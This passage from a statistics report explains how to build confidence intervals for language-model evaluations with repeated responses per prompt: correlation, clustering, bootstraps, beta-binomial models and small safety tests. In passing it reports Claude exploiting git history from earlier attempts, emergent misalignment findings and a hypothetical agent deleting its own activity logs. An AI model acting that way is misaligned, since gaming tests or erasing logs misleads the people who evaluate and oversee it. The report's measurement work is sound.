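p_i(1 − p_i)(1 + (R − 1)r)/R.

With ten responses per prompt and r = 0.1, the variance of a prompt's mean score is 1.9 times what it would be if the responses were independent. An interval for the score on these exact prompts uses only the variation within prompts, so it would be too narrow. Correlated responses also differ less from one another, which makes the estimate of μ_w too small by a factor of 1 − r. Together, the two effects make the interval too narrow by a factor of √(1.9/0.9), or about 1.45.

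A confidence interval for prompts in general is more reliable when it is calculated from the spread of the prompt averages, because that spread already includes the extra variation from correlation between answers to the same prompt. For the same reason, Liang and Zeger's standard errors remain valid even when the working correlation is wrong. Neither method is protected if answers to different prompts are also correlated.

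Some software produces several answers in one search. Beam search extends a fixed number of promising partial answers at each step and discards the rest. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* obtained its ten responses per question from one run of beam sampling, a randomised version, with ten beams. Whether a partial answer is kept depends on the others, and the final answers often share an opening, so they are not independent draws and their average may not equal p_i. Shared openings make the interval for these exact prompts too narrow, but the selection can also make the answers differ more, so the interval could end up too narrow or too wide. An evaluator can check for these effects by drawing ordinary samples for some of the prompts and comparing the success rates and how often the answers agree.

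If a provider caches an answer and returns it each time, r is 1 and ten responses give no more information than one. The estimate of μ_w is zero, so the interval for these exact prompts has no width, but the interval from the prompt averages remains valid. Zhou and colleagues note that constant caching would produce a ρ near 1, which only Qwen-Turbo approached, at 0.95. A consistent model would also produce a ρ near 1 if the evaluator recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong. Comparing the text of the answers better distinguishes caching from consistency, because long answers sampled at an ordinary temperature should rarely match word for word.

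### Changes during the run

A model behind a commercial interface may change over time. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that repeated queries are draws from one distribution only if that distribution is stable over time. Many responses collected at one moment give a good estimate for that moment, but the estimate may not hold later. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on identical prediction tasks for 18 months. In November 2024, a change on the provider's side shifted one model's typical error by nearly half a unit within a day.

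A shift like this affects all prompts at once, so even the interval from the prompt averages can be too narrow. In the uniform example with 100 prompts and ten responses each, the standard error is 3.16 points for prompts in general and 1.29 points for these exact prompts. If the model's average also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the evaluator collects all the responses on one day, the correct standard errors for a claim about the model's usual performance are 3.74 and 2.38 points. Adding more prompts on the same day would not reduce the part of the error that comes from day-to-day variation.

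The usual size of such shifts is unclear. *GardenBench* (2026) found that daily accuracy in the second half of August 2026 moved enough to change the ranking of models. But ordinary sampling noise also moves daily scores. In the example above, sampling one response to each of the 100 prompts every day would give daily scores a standard deviation of √(μ_w/N), or 4.1 points, even if the model never changed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though the company had not measured the effect. The report recommends running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days.

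This schedule also lets the evaluator check whether something common to all the prompts changed between rounds. If the evaluator runs the whole benchmark once per round and records the times, the round totals should vary by about √(μ_w/N). A larger spread, or a trend, suggests such a change. Zhou and colleagues compared pass rates across their five run numbers and found gaps of at most 1.4 points, consistent with chance. However, they had submitted the runs in batches that the provider could process in any order, so the run numbers did not show when each run took place. They also tested different models on different days, so a drop in scores on one day would have looked like a difference between models.

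### Agents and judges that see earlier work

An agent can use information left behind by its earlier attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of changes to the code) from earlier attempts. Performance can then change over successive attempts, as it can when a person is measured repeatedly. The advantage also raises the score, and a wider confidence interval would not correct that bias.

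Leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several attempts fail together. If these attempts all belong to one task, the interval for these exact tasks is too narrow. The interval for the wider population of tasks is also too narrow if the same machine serves many tasks. Anthropic recommends starting every attempt in a clean environment. An evaluator who suspects a problem can compare success rates by attempt number and rerun some later attempts in a clean environment.

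Repeating a test under the same conditions does not show how those conditions affect the results. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits on computing resources than with strict ones. Repeating the test only under the strict limits would give similar success rates each time, with no sign that the limits had lowered them.

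Verdicts can also depend on each other when a language model grades several answers in one call, because its earlier verdicts stay in its context. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). The other two models showed similar patterns.

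Part of this gap could arise even if verdicts didn't influence each other. Each proposal appears once per batch, so each acceptance leaves one fewer good proposal. A judge that always gave the same verdict on the same proposal would therefore still show a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. The observed gap is larger, which suggests that earlier verdicts affect later ones.

When neighbouring verdicts tend to differ, their errors partly cancel, so an interval that assumes independence is slightly too wide. If a judge were lenient in some calls and strict in others, the interval would be too narrow, because all the verdicts in a call would move together. It is safest to grade each response in its own call. If responses share a call, the evaluator can shuffle their order and check whether verdicts depend on the previous one or vary more between calls than independence would predict. *Anchoring Bias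 in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a more direct test, which adds a randomly chosen score to the judge's prompt and presents it as a genuine earlier evaluation. If verdicts are independent of earlier ones, the average score should be the same with and without this addition.

### When several models answer the same prompts

In most studies of patients, each visit belongs to one patient, so visits are nested within patients. If a study tests only one model, responses are nested within prompts in the same way. When several models each answer every prompt, the design is crossed, as with Zhou and colleagues' 16 models and 99 problems.

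People can be part of crossed designs too. In *Use of a health information exchange system in the emergency care*, the same child could visit several emergency departments, so the analysis allowed for differences between patients and between departments. *LearnLM* (2024), from Google, had teaching experts play learners with several AI tutors, and other experts rate the conversations. Each person used or rated each system several times, so the 10,192 ratings were not independent, and the analysis treated people as a source of variation.

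The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* scored single answers and also compared pairs of answers. In the comparisons, on average 13.6% of their repeated verdicts differed from the majority. The analysis of the single-answer scores treats each question and answer as a subject and each repetition as a rater, as if the design were crossed. But the repetitions are really nested within the answers, because the seventh repetition on one question shares only its number with the seventh on another. This should make little difference to the estimate because the "raters" should hardly differ on average.

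In a crossed design, σ_b² for one model combines the difficulty that a prompt has for all models, with variance σ_q², and the model's particular strengths and weaknesses, with variance σ_mq². If the models' overall success rates have variance σ_m², the average over M models and N prompts has variance

σ_m²/M + σ_q²/N + σ_mq²/(MN) + μ_w/(MNR).

The first term shrinks only with more models. It belongs in the calculation if the claim is about language models in general, and each model is then a cluster. With the detailed instructions, the pass rates of Zhou and colleagues' 16 models ranged from 30.9% to 86.7% and averaged 62.4%. Their standard deviation was about 18 points, so the choice of models alone gives that average a standard error of about 4.5 points. Pooling all 7,920 programs as if they were independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points. Even 4.5 points is probably too low,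 because the models came from only five providers and were not a random sample.

The variance between models, σ_m², is irrelevant to a claim about one named model, just as testing the accuracy of a particular thermometer requires many patients but only that thermometer. Didenko and colleagues write that ranking models requires treating the models as clusters, and warn that with 11 to 20 clusters a test at the 5% level gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. They are right if the conclusion is meant to extend to other models. A ranking of their twenty named models needs only enough prompts and responses, and the shared difficulty σ_q² cancels when two of those models answer the same prompts.

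### The average over prompts and the effect within a prompt

Laird and Ware's approach describes individuals, while Liang and Zeger's describes averages, and for right-or-wrong answers the two can give different sizes for the same effect. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts are easy for a model, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. Each worked example added to a prompt triples the odds of a correct answer (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). As examples are added, the success rate of each kind of prompt follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%.

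| Worked examples | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average | Odds for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 96.4% | 25.0% | 60.7% | 1.55 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 50.0% | 74.4% | 2.90 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 6.87 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90.0% | 94.9% | 18.7 |

The first example triples the odds on every prompt, but multiplies the odds for the average by only 1.55. Although the average is 50%, no prompt is on the steep part of the curve around 50%, where tripling the odds would raise 50% to 75%. The easy prompts have little room to improve, and the hard ones are still near the flat bottom of the curve.

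Statisticians call the tripling a cluster-specific effect and the factor of 1.55 a population-average, or marginal, effect. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a guide for trials that randomise groups of people, distinguishes the two by the order of averaging and comparing. For a marginal effect, the analyst averages the outcomes under each condition across everyone and then compares the conditions. For a cluster-specific effect, the analyst compares the conditions within each cluster and then averages those comparisons.

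The order makes no difference for changes in percentage points. In the first example, scores rise by 6.4 points on easy prompts and 15 on hard ones, and the average of these, 10.7, equals the rise in the average score. *Risk prediction in multicentre studies when there is confounding by cluster* likewise notes that the marginal and cluster-specific effects coincide in linear models, but that the marginal effect is closer to zero in logistic models with a random level for each cluster. The gap grows as prompts vary more in difficulty. If the prompts' log-odds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the marginal effect on the log-odds is roughly the cluster-specific effect divided by √(1 + 0.35σ²). With σ = 3, the marginal effect is about half as large.

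A developer deciding whether to add the worked example to every prompt needs the population-average effect, while a researcher asking how the example changes the model's chances on a given question needs the cluster-specific one. An odds ratio for the average score also doesn't transfer well between benchmarks. If every prompt started at a 50% success rate, the worked example would still triple the odds on each prompt, but the score would rise to 75% instead of 61%, so the effect would appear much stronger.

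## Is the score about these prompts or about prompts in general?

A company choosing a model to answer customers' questions wants to know how the model will do on questions nobody has asked yet. Its target is the model's average success rate over the wider population that the evaluation's prompts represent, called the prompt-population target. A safety team that has patched a model against ten known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) wants to know how the patched model does on those ten. Its target is the model's true average on exactly the N prompts in the evaluation, called the fixed-benchmark target. The company and the safety team could run the same evaluation and get the same score, but they would need different error bars.

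### The variance for each target

On a fixed benchmark, the success rates p_i are constants. An evaluator who repeated the study would send the same prompts again, so only the responses would change. The between-prompt term of the two-stage model drops out, which leaves

Var(score, same prompts) = μ_w/(NR),

where μ_w is now averaged over these N prompts only.

If repeating the study would also mean drawing new prompts, the variance is the full (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N. Some sets of N prompts are easier than others, and the extra σ_b²/N is the variance of a set's true average around the population average.

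In the uniform example with 100 prompts and ten responses to each, the standard error is 1.29 points for the fixed benchmark and 3.16 points for the population. The pooled standard error of 1.58 points is 22% too large for the fixed benchmark and half the correct size for the population.

For the fixed benchmark, the pooled standard error is too large by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), regardless of how many responses the evaluator collects per prompt. For the population of prompts, it is too small by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect, which grows with the number of responses per prompt.

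Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.744 on their coding problems. At that value, the first formula predicts that pooled intervals will be 1.98 times too wide for the fixed benchmark. They measured a median ratio of 1.96, with a range from 1.55 to 4.50. The table shows the widths of their 95% intervals for three models, in percentage points.

| Model | Fixed benchmark | Pooled | Prompt population |
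|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 1.9 | 8.4 | 18.6 |

Zhou and colleagues also simulated thousands of datasets resembling the data from three of their models, so that they knew the true values. The pooled 95% interval contained the population average in only 60% to 72% of the datasets, and the fixed-benchmark average in nearly all of them. The fixed-benchmark interval contained the fixed-benchmark average in 91% to 95% of the datasets, but the population average in only 12% to 48%.

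Whether one model beats another can depend on whether the score is about these prompts or prompts in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 53.3% of its runs and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 48.7%. The within-problem variances that Zhou and colleagues report give this difference a standard error of about 1.5 points on the 99 problems. The 95% interval is therefore 1.7 to 7.5 points, so Sonnet was better on those problems. When the researchers allowed for the choice of problems, they could not separate the two models at the 95% level, nor 11 of the other 14 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

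### The case for prompts in general

Psychologists have debated the same question. *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Clark, 1973) criticised studies that tested a sample of people on a sample of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistical tests accounted for the sampling of people but treated the words as if they were the whole language.

Suppose a psychologist compares how fast people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the nouns happen to be shorter. Most participants will read the nouns faster, and recruiting more participants will only make the difference look more certain. The result is true of those 40 words, but a colleague who picked another 40 might find the opposite. Clark argued that researchers who want to generalise beyond their words must treat the words as a random sample too. Collecting more responses to the same prompts is like recruiting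 more people to read the same 40 words.

Miller applies the same idea to AI evaluations. He assumes that the questions come at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population", because an evaluation is usually meant to measure an underlying skill. Wang agrees and gives an example without sampling noise, in which two models each answer 100 true/false questions the same way every time. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52, so the second is certainly better on these questions. But the number of correct answers from a model at this level would vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better at such questions in general.

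Wang allows two exceptions, where only the specific questions matter. One is a test with public questions that people are supposed to learn, such as a driving theory test. The other is a set of important open problems, such as P versus NP, where a solution is valuable even if the model can't solve similar problems. The safety team with ten known jailbreaks is in a similar position, as is an evaluator checking whether a published score is reproducible.

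### When the prompts are not a random sample

One objection to the population reading is that hardly anyone draws benchmark prompts at random from a defined population. People write them, collect them from exams or websites, and throw out the ones that seem too easy. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode. They point out that this is a complete list of what the site published in one period, not a random draw. They call the population reading of their results an idealisation, so they also report the fixed-benchmark interval.

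The objection is correct about the sampling, but switching to the fixed-benchmark interval only helps if readers also limit their conclusions to that benchmark. Someone who infers from a coding score that a model is good at coding is already generalising to other problems, and an interval without σ_b² omits how much the choice of problems could have moved the score. The population interval partly addresses this by estimating how much the score would change if the same people had produced another set of prompts in the same way.

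That interval is best read as a minimum, because it leaves out any bias in how people chose the prompts. If the benchmark in the uniform example had excluded every prompt with a success rate above 80%, the model's average on the kind of prompt that remained would be 40% instead of 50%, and the spread among the remaining prompts would not reveal the ten-point difference.

Some evaluators avoid the difficulty by defining the population. *SceneFactory-3D* (2026), a safety test for driving software, generates its traffic scenes with a program and computes its intervals by treating the scenes as draws from that program. The population is real because the evaluator can always generate more scenes, but it consists of simulated scenes rather than actual traffic.

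*BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether models reveal dangerous biological information, is more cautious. Its intervals reflect variation across its scenarios but, according to its statistical notes, do not cover repeated generations or all possible misuse requests. This leaves it unclear which scenarios the score is meant to describe. If the claim is only about the benchmark's scenarios, differences between them are not a source of error, and the uncertainty comes from the repeated generations that the intervals leave out. Intervals based on the spread between scenarios make sense only if the claim extends to other scenarios of the same kind.

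### When to adjust for clusters

Economists have a more precise version of the objection. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2023) argues that correlation within groups is not by itself a reason to adjust. As Didenko and colleagues summarise it, the need to cluster depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned the treatments.

For sampling, this agrees with the two formulas. If the prompts are a few out of many, σ_b² belongs in the variance, and if they are the whole population, it doesn't. The argument also covers the cases in between. Suppose that an exam board has a pool of M questions and the evaluator draws N of them at random. The variance of the score as an estimate of the model's average over the pool is approximately

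(1 − N/M)σ_b²/N + μ_w/(NR).

In the uniform example, the standard error is 2.42 points when the 100 prompts come from a pool of 200. It falls to 1.29, the fixed-benchmark figure, when the pool contains only those 100 prompts, and rises to 3.16 when the pool is very large. Few benchmarks contain a large share of the questions their users care about, so in answer to Abadie and colleagues' point about sampling, the prompts are usually a small part of a larger pool, even if nobody drew them at random.

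Assignment matters when an evaluator compares two conditions, such as an old and a new set of instructions. Suppose the new instructions make no difference, and the evaluator can collect at most 1,000 responses.

- If the evaluator randomly gives half of the 100 prompts the old instructions and half the new ones, with ten responses each, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points.
- If every prompt gets both sets of instructions, with five responses to each, it is 2.6 points for these prompts.

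The pooled formula gives 3.2 points for both designs. In the first design, σ_b² matters even for a claim about these exact 100 prompts, because chance decides which half gets the harder ones. Anthropic gives compatible advice for groups of related questions, recommending clustering on the unit of randomization, such as a passage that several questions share.

### Safety tests with very few scenarios

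The two targets differ most when an evaluator collects many responses to a few prompts, which is common in safety research. Research on emergent misalignment is a well-known example. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect, measured it partly with eight open-ended questions, which many later studies reused. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found that many studies of the effect use about 50 questions and some use fewer than ten. They conclude that such small sets undermine claims that go beyond the questions used.

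The difference can be large. In an invented example, a model gives misaligned answers 80% of the time on two of eight questions and never on the other six. With 100 answers to each question, the score is about 20%, and the 95% interval for these eight questions runs from 18.6% to 21.4%. The standard error calculated from the spread of the eight averages is 13 points, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from below zero to 46%. The impossible lower limit is a sign that eight questions are too few for this formula, and they are also too few to say much about other questions.

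A score of zero on a few questions also doesn't show that the model would score zero on similar ones. Suppose a share q of all questions of this kind would always produce a misaligned answer. Eight randomly chosen questions would include none of them with probability (1 − q)⁸, which is 5% when q is 0.31. So even if a model gives no misaligned answer in 8,000 attempts at those eight questions, up to about 31% of similar questions could still trigger one. With 50 questions, the limit is about 6%.

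Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared the eight questions with a much larger test. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested the results on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, with ten responses to each open-ended prompt. Models trained on two of the datasets, one of insecure code and one of faulty mathematics, scored an average of 0.00 on the eight questions. On the larger test, training on the insecure code moved the models 18% of the way from their original rate of discriminatory answers to the worst possible rate. Training on the faulty mathematics moved them 31% of the way to the worst possible rate of deception. The two tests ranked 21% of the pairs of datasets in opposite orders.

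Sampling error is only part of the reason. Many items in the larger test are designed to provoke a particular behaviour, while the eight questions are more neutral. The eight-question test did better than its length would suggest. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average change on the larger test, compared with 0.90 for a 56-question version.

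Domingues and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the test items, so the intervals support claims about similar items. They note that the intervals don't support claims about what would happen if someone retrained the models, because they trained each model only once on each dataset.

Error bars can cover more than one source of variation if the evaluator samples each of them. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful advice in a prompt makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They presented the same advice either as earlier answers to continue or as documents to consult. They used 64 questions and, for each of two topics (finance and extreme sports), ten separately drawn sets of advice. To compute error bars, they averaged repeated responses to the same question, then resampled both the questions and the sets of advice.

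With Gemini 3.1 Pro, presenting the financial advice as earlier answers raised the rate of misaligned responses by 30 percentage points compared with presenting it as documents. The difference ranged from 11 to 41 points across the ten sets. An evaluator with only one set could have collected thousands of responses and reported a narrow interval around 11 or 41 points. Because all ten differences were positive, the direction of the effect is well supported for sets of this kind.

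The size of the effect still depends on the population of questions. On 35 new questions from a collection designed to bring out bad traits, the difference for the financial advice was between 53 and 58 points in each of four prompt formats. Liu and colleagues' error bars for the original 64 questions apply only to similar questions, so no one could have predicted this difference from them.

Error bars for either target also omit uncertainty from grading. When Gupta and colleagues graded the same responses with different judge models and cut-off rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

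Small safety tests can still be useful, because some safety claims are about a single scenario. If an agent deletes its own activity logs in 30 of 100 runs of one test, the developer knows that the agent can do this and has a fair estimate of how often it does so in that test. The developer would need many more scenarios to estimate how often the agent would do it in ordinary use.

### Error bars from resampling within problems

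Developers' own charts often show uncertainty about the score on a fixed set of prompts without saying so. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) reports results on 76 biology problems that at least one human expert solved and 23 that a panel of experts could not. Claude models attempted each problem five times. The captions of both accuracy charts include the sentence "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems."

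A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times and measuring how much the result changes. To resample within problems, an analyst keeps all 23 problems and, for each one, draws five results with replacement from the model's five results. A problem the model solved twice might have one success or three in a resample, while one it solved all five times always has five. The spread of the resampled scores estimates √(μ_w/(NR)), the standard error for the fixed benchmark. It does not include σ_b², because every resample has the same problems.

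The method's error bars are slightly too narrow even for that target. They use the observed p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) without the correction factor R/(R − 1), which makes them about 11% too short with five attempts. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, which also had five runs per problem, nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true fixed-benchmark average in only 86% to 91% of datasets.

Anthropic does not state what the bars represent. Arawjo complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that the label could refer to a standard error or to a confidence interval at an unstated level. A 95% interval would be about twice as long as bars showing one standard error on either side.

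Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are detailed enough to compare the two targets. On the 23 problems that the experts could not solve, the model succeeded in 27 of 115 attempts (23.5%). Of the problems it solved at least once, it solved 44% at least four times and 44% only once or twice. These figures fit only if it solved nine problems, with four in each of those groups and one that it solved three times. Depending on the exact counts, the standard error for these 23 problems, from resampling within each problem, would be 1.8 to 2.6 points. The standard error for problems in general, from the spread of the 23 averages, would be 6.7 to 8.0 points.

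Vals AI estimates the same target by running a bioinformatics benchmark three times in full and plotting the standard error of the three total scores.

Error bars of this kind are appropriate for the claim that Claude solves some problems on this list that a panel of experts could not. They would need to be roughly two and a half to four times as long for a claim about how often Opus 4.6 would solve new problems of similar difficulty.

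## Which error bars and tests respect the grouping?

Error bars for a claim about prompts in general have to reflect both the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses. Several methods do this, from a one-line formula to a full statistical model. They give similar intervals for one model's average score on a hundred or more prompts with the same number of responses to each. The choice of method matters more when there are few prompts, when some prompts have more responses than others, or when the evaluator compares models.

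### Prompt averages and the cluster-robust formula

The simplest method reduces each prompt to its observed success rate p̂_i and treats the N rates as the data. If p̄ is their average, the standard error is

√(Σ(p̂_i − p̄)²/(N(N − 1))).

Miller recommends this calculation for resampled answers. In the uniform example, with 100 prompts and ten responses to each, the observed rates have a variance of about 0.1, so the standard error is √(0.1/100), or 3.16 percentage points, as before.

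Statistical software often offers a cluster-robust standard error instead, which starts from the individual responses. If s_ij is the result of response j to prompt i, s̄ is the average of all n responses, and each prompt is a cluster, the formula is

√(Σ_i(Σ_j(s_ij − s̄))²)/n.

The clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each prompt before squaring them. If the responses to a prompt tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations accumulate instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Miller gives a nearly identical formula for questions that share a passage of text.

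When every prompt has R responses, the inner sum is R(p̂_i − p̄) and n is NR. The R cancels, leaving

√(Σ(p̂_i − p̄)²)/N.

This formula differs from the first only in having N² instead of N(N − 1) under the root, which makes the result 0.5% smaller with 100 prompts and 18% smaller with three. For the three prompts in the first table of this report, with averages of 1, 0.5 and 0, the result is 0.24 instead of 0.29. Multiplying the variance by N/(N − 1) removes the difference.

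The two methods can disagree more when the number of responses varies between prompts, because they then estimate different averages. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% on the other half, and the evaluator collects ten responses to each easy prompt but 30 to each hard one. The average over prompts is 50%, but the average over responses is 30%. A cluster-robust standard error for the 30% can be correct, but the 30% itself depends on how the evaluator divided the responses among prompts. Averaging within prompts first is better if every prompt should count equally.

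### Resampling whole prompts

To bootstrap over prompts, the evaluator draws N prompts with replacement from the N in the benchmark and keeps all the responses to each, counting a prompt twice if it is drawn twice. The evaluator then computes the score, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores as a 95% interval. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) used simulations to compare five ways of resampling repeated outputs. It recommends this one, with three or five runs per input if the budget allows.

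Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average. It is more useful for measures such as precision, the share of flagged cases that are true positives. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* points out that even if everyone in a study contributes the same number of texts, the number flagged by a classifier will probably differ from person to person. Precision uses only the flagged texts, so the clusters are then unequal in size. A bootstrap over people accounts for this automatically because it recalculates precision for each resample.

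It may seem that the evaluator should also resample the responses within each chosen prompt, since the model's answers are random too. But the observed rates already contain that randomness. Their expected variance is σ_b² + μ_w/R, which is exactly what the standard error of the score requires. Resampling the responses adds noise around rates that are already noisy. The extra variance per prompt averages

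((R − 1)/R) × μ_w/R.

In the uniform example, this adds 0.015 to 0.1, so the standard error rises from 3.16 to 3.39 points. The inflation is largest when success rates hardly differ between prompts. If the model had the same success rate on every prompt, resampling at both levels with ten responses per prompt would nearly double the variance and make the interval 38% too wide.

Zhou and colleagues used the two-level version for their coding benchmark. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the population average in their simulations.

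| Method | Coverage across the three models |
|---|---|
| Resampling problems and runs | 94.9% to 95.6% |
| Resampling problems only | 93.5% to 94.8% |
| Normal interval from the problem averages | 92.7% to 94.9% |

The two-level bootstrap did slightly better because two errors offset each other. Percentile bootstrap intervals are a little too narrow with 99 problems, and double counting the sampling noise made them 0.3% to 4.8% wider. This increase was small because most of the variance lay between problems. Where sampling noise is a larger share of the variance, the same method could produce intervals that are clearly too wide, so resampling prompts alone is the better default.

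Some packages automatically resample whole clusters, such as all the repeated answers to one question. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library with a function for this. The paper cites Miller for the claim that allowing for repeated sampling can more than triple the standard error. Miller measured that factor for different questions about the same passage, so it isn't evidence about repeated answers to one question.

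### Modelling the success rates

The methods so far make no assumption about how success rates are distributed across prompts. A mixed-effects logistic regression does. It gives each prompt its own level on the log-odds scale:

log(p_i/(1 − p_i)) = β + u_i,

where the u_i come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The software finds the β and τ that make the observed counts of correct answers most likely, averaging over the possible values of each u_i. The documentation of vitals, an evaluation package from tidyverse, suggests mixed models or their Bayesian counterparts when each sample has several runs. These models handle unequal numbers of responses, and the evaluator can add other influences on the score, such as the wording of the instructions.

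The interval for β has to be converted into an interval for the score. Transforming β into a probability gives the success rate on the median prompt, which differs from the average success rate. With β = 2 and τ = 3, the model succeeds 88% of the time on the median prompt but only about 72% on average, because hard prompts lower the average more than easy prompts raise it. The evaluator has to average the success rates over the fitted distribution of prompts, and repeat this for other plausible values of β and τ to get the interval.

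A normal distribution also fits some benchmarks badly. Zhou and colleagues' models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. The observed log-odds for such a problem are infinite, so the regression can fit many such problems only with a very large τ.

A beta distribution is often a better choice because it can place most prompts near 0 and 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use one in a Bayesian model. They designed it for related questions, but it works the same way if each cluster is one prompt with R responses. The success rates follow

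p_i ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)),

where θ is the population average and d measures how similar the prompts are. The intraclass correlation is then ρ = 1/(1 + d). The uniform distribution has θ = 0.5 and d = 2, which gives the familiar 1/3. For GPT-4.1, Zhou and colleagues' fitted distribution has a d of 0.28, so ρ is 0.78.

Given θ and d, the number of correct responses to a prompt follows a beta-binomial distribution. The interval takes three steps.

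1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior, the distribution that expresses what is plausible before seeing the data. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform distribution for θ and an exponential one with mean 1 for d.
2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed counts.
3. Resample the values of θ in proportion to these weights, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The result is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing θ if the model and the prior are right. It never extends below 0% or above 100%, and the calculation takes less than a second.

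The beta shape has some empirical support. Wang combined the answers of models with similar accuracy and found that a beta distribution with d = 1 described the spread across questions well. Zhou and colleagues fitted beta distributions to half of their problems and predicted pass@3 on the other half. Predictions for a single split were off by 6.4 points on average, mainly because the two halves contained different problems. Averaged over 50 splits per model, the error was 1.0 point.

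### What goes wrong with few prompts

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normal. Because responses are grouped by prompt, the interval is reliable only when there are many prompts, however many responses there are.

Suppose a fifth of all questions of a certain kind always trigger a harmful answer and the rest never do. An evaluator draws eight of these questions and samples each one 100 times. In 17% of such studies, none of the eight is a trigger question, so every question's average is zero, the standard error is zero, and the interval is the single point 0%. Across all such studies, the interval contains the true rate of 20% only 82% of the time.

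The standard correction for small samples replaces 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t distribution, 2.36 for eight prompts. That raises the coverage only to 83%, because a larger multiplier doesn't widen the interval when the estimated standard error is zero. A Wilson interval contains the true rate in 94% of studies. It includes every candidate rate p for which the observed score is within 1.96√(p(1 − p)/N) of p. This standard error depends on p rather than the observed score, so the interval has width even when the observed score is zero. If none of the eight prompts triggers a harmful answer, the interval runs from 0% to 32%.

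The Wilson interval applies directly here only because each question gets the same result every time, so the eight questions give eight right-or-wrong observations. If responses to the same prompt vary, the evaluator can replace N with the effective sample size, although this is a rough estimate with eight prompts.

Bowyer and colleagues tested interval methods more broadly by drawing 100 true success rates and generating 200 datasets from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

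In a second set of simulations, the questions came in clusters of varying difficulty. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave correct coverage in small datasets, and the bootstrap also fell short. Only the Bayesian clustered model had correct coverage at every size. The test favoured this model because the simulated data came from the same distributions as its prior, but its coverage stayed close to ideal when the researchers changed how they chose the true success rate. In the runs with a fixed success rate, however, they still drew the spread parameter d from the distribution the model assumed, so those runs don't show how well it works on a benchmark with a very different spread.

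These results are compatible with the much milder errors that Zhou and colleagues found, because they simulated 99 problems, each its own cluster, whereas 100 questions in groups make fewer than 100 clusters. The number of prompts should therefore guide the choice of method. Didenko and colleagues' warning about false positives with 11 to 20 clusters, discussed earlier for model comparisons, applies equally when the clusters are prompts.

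*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested many interval methods on 15 to 100 items with one run per item. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow almost everywhere, and for differences between two conditions with right-or-wrong results, none of them reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. One demonstration compared eight prompt wordings for sorting support tickets. With 20 tickets, the percentile bootstrap interval for the difference between two wordings contained the true difference 88% of the time. A version meant to correct for bias and skewness did so only 82% of the time.

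Arawjo's software, evalstats, uses the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. It also includes a Wilson interval adapted for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves its validation to future work. The 2026 simulations give good reason to distrust a bootstrap over 20 prompts, but they don't show which interval works best when each prompt has several responses.

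### Two models on the same prompts

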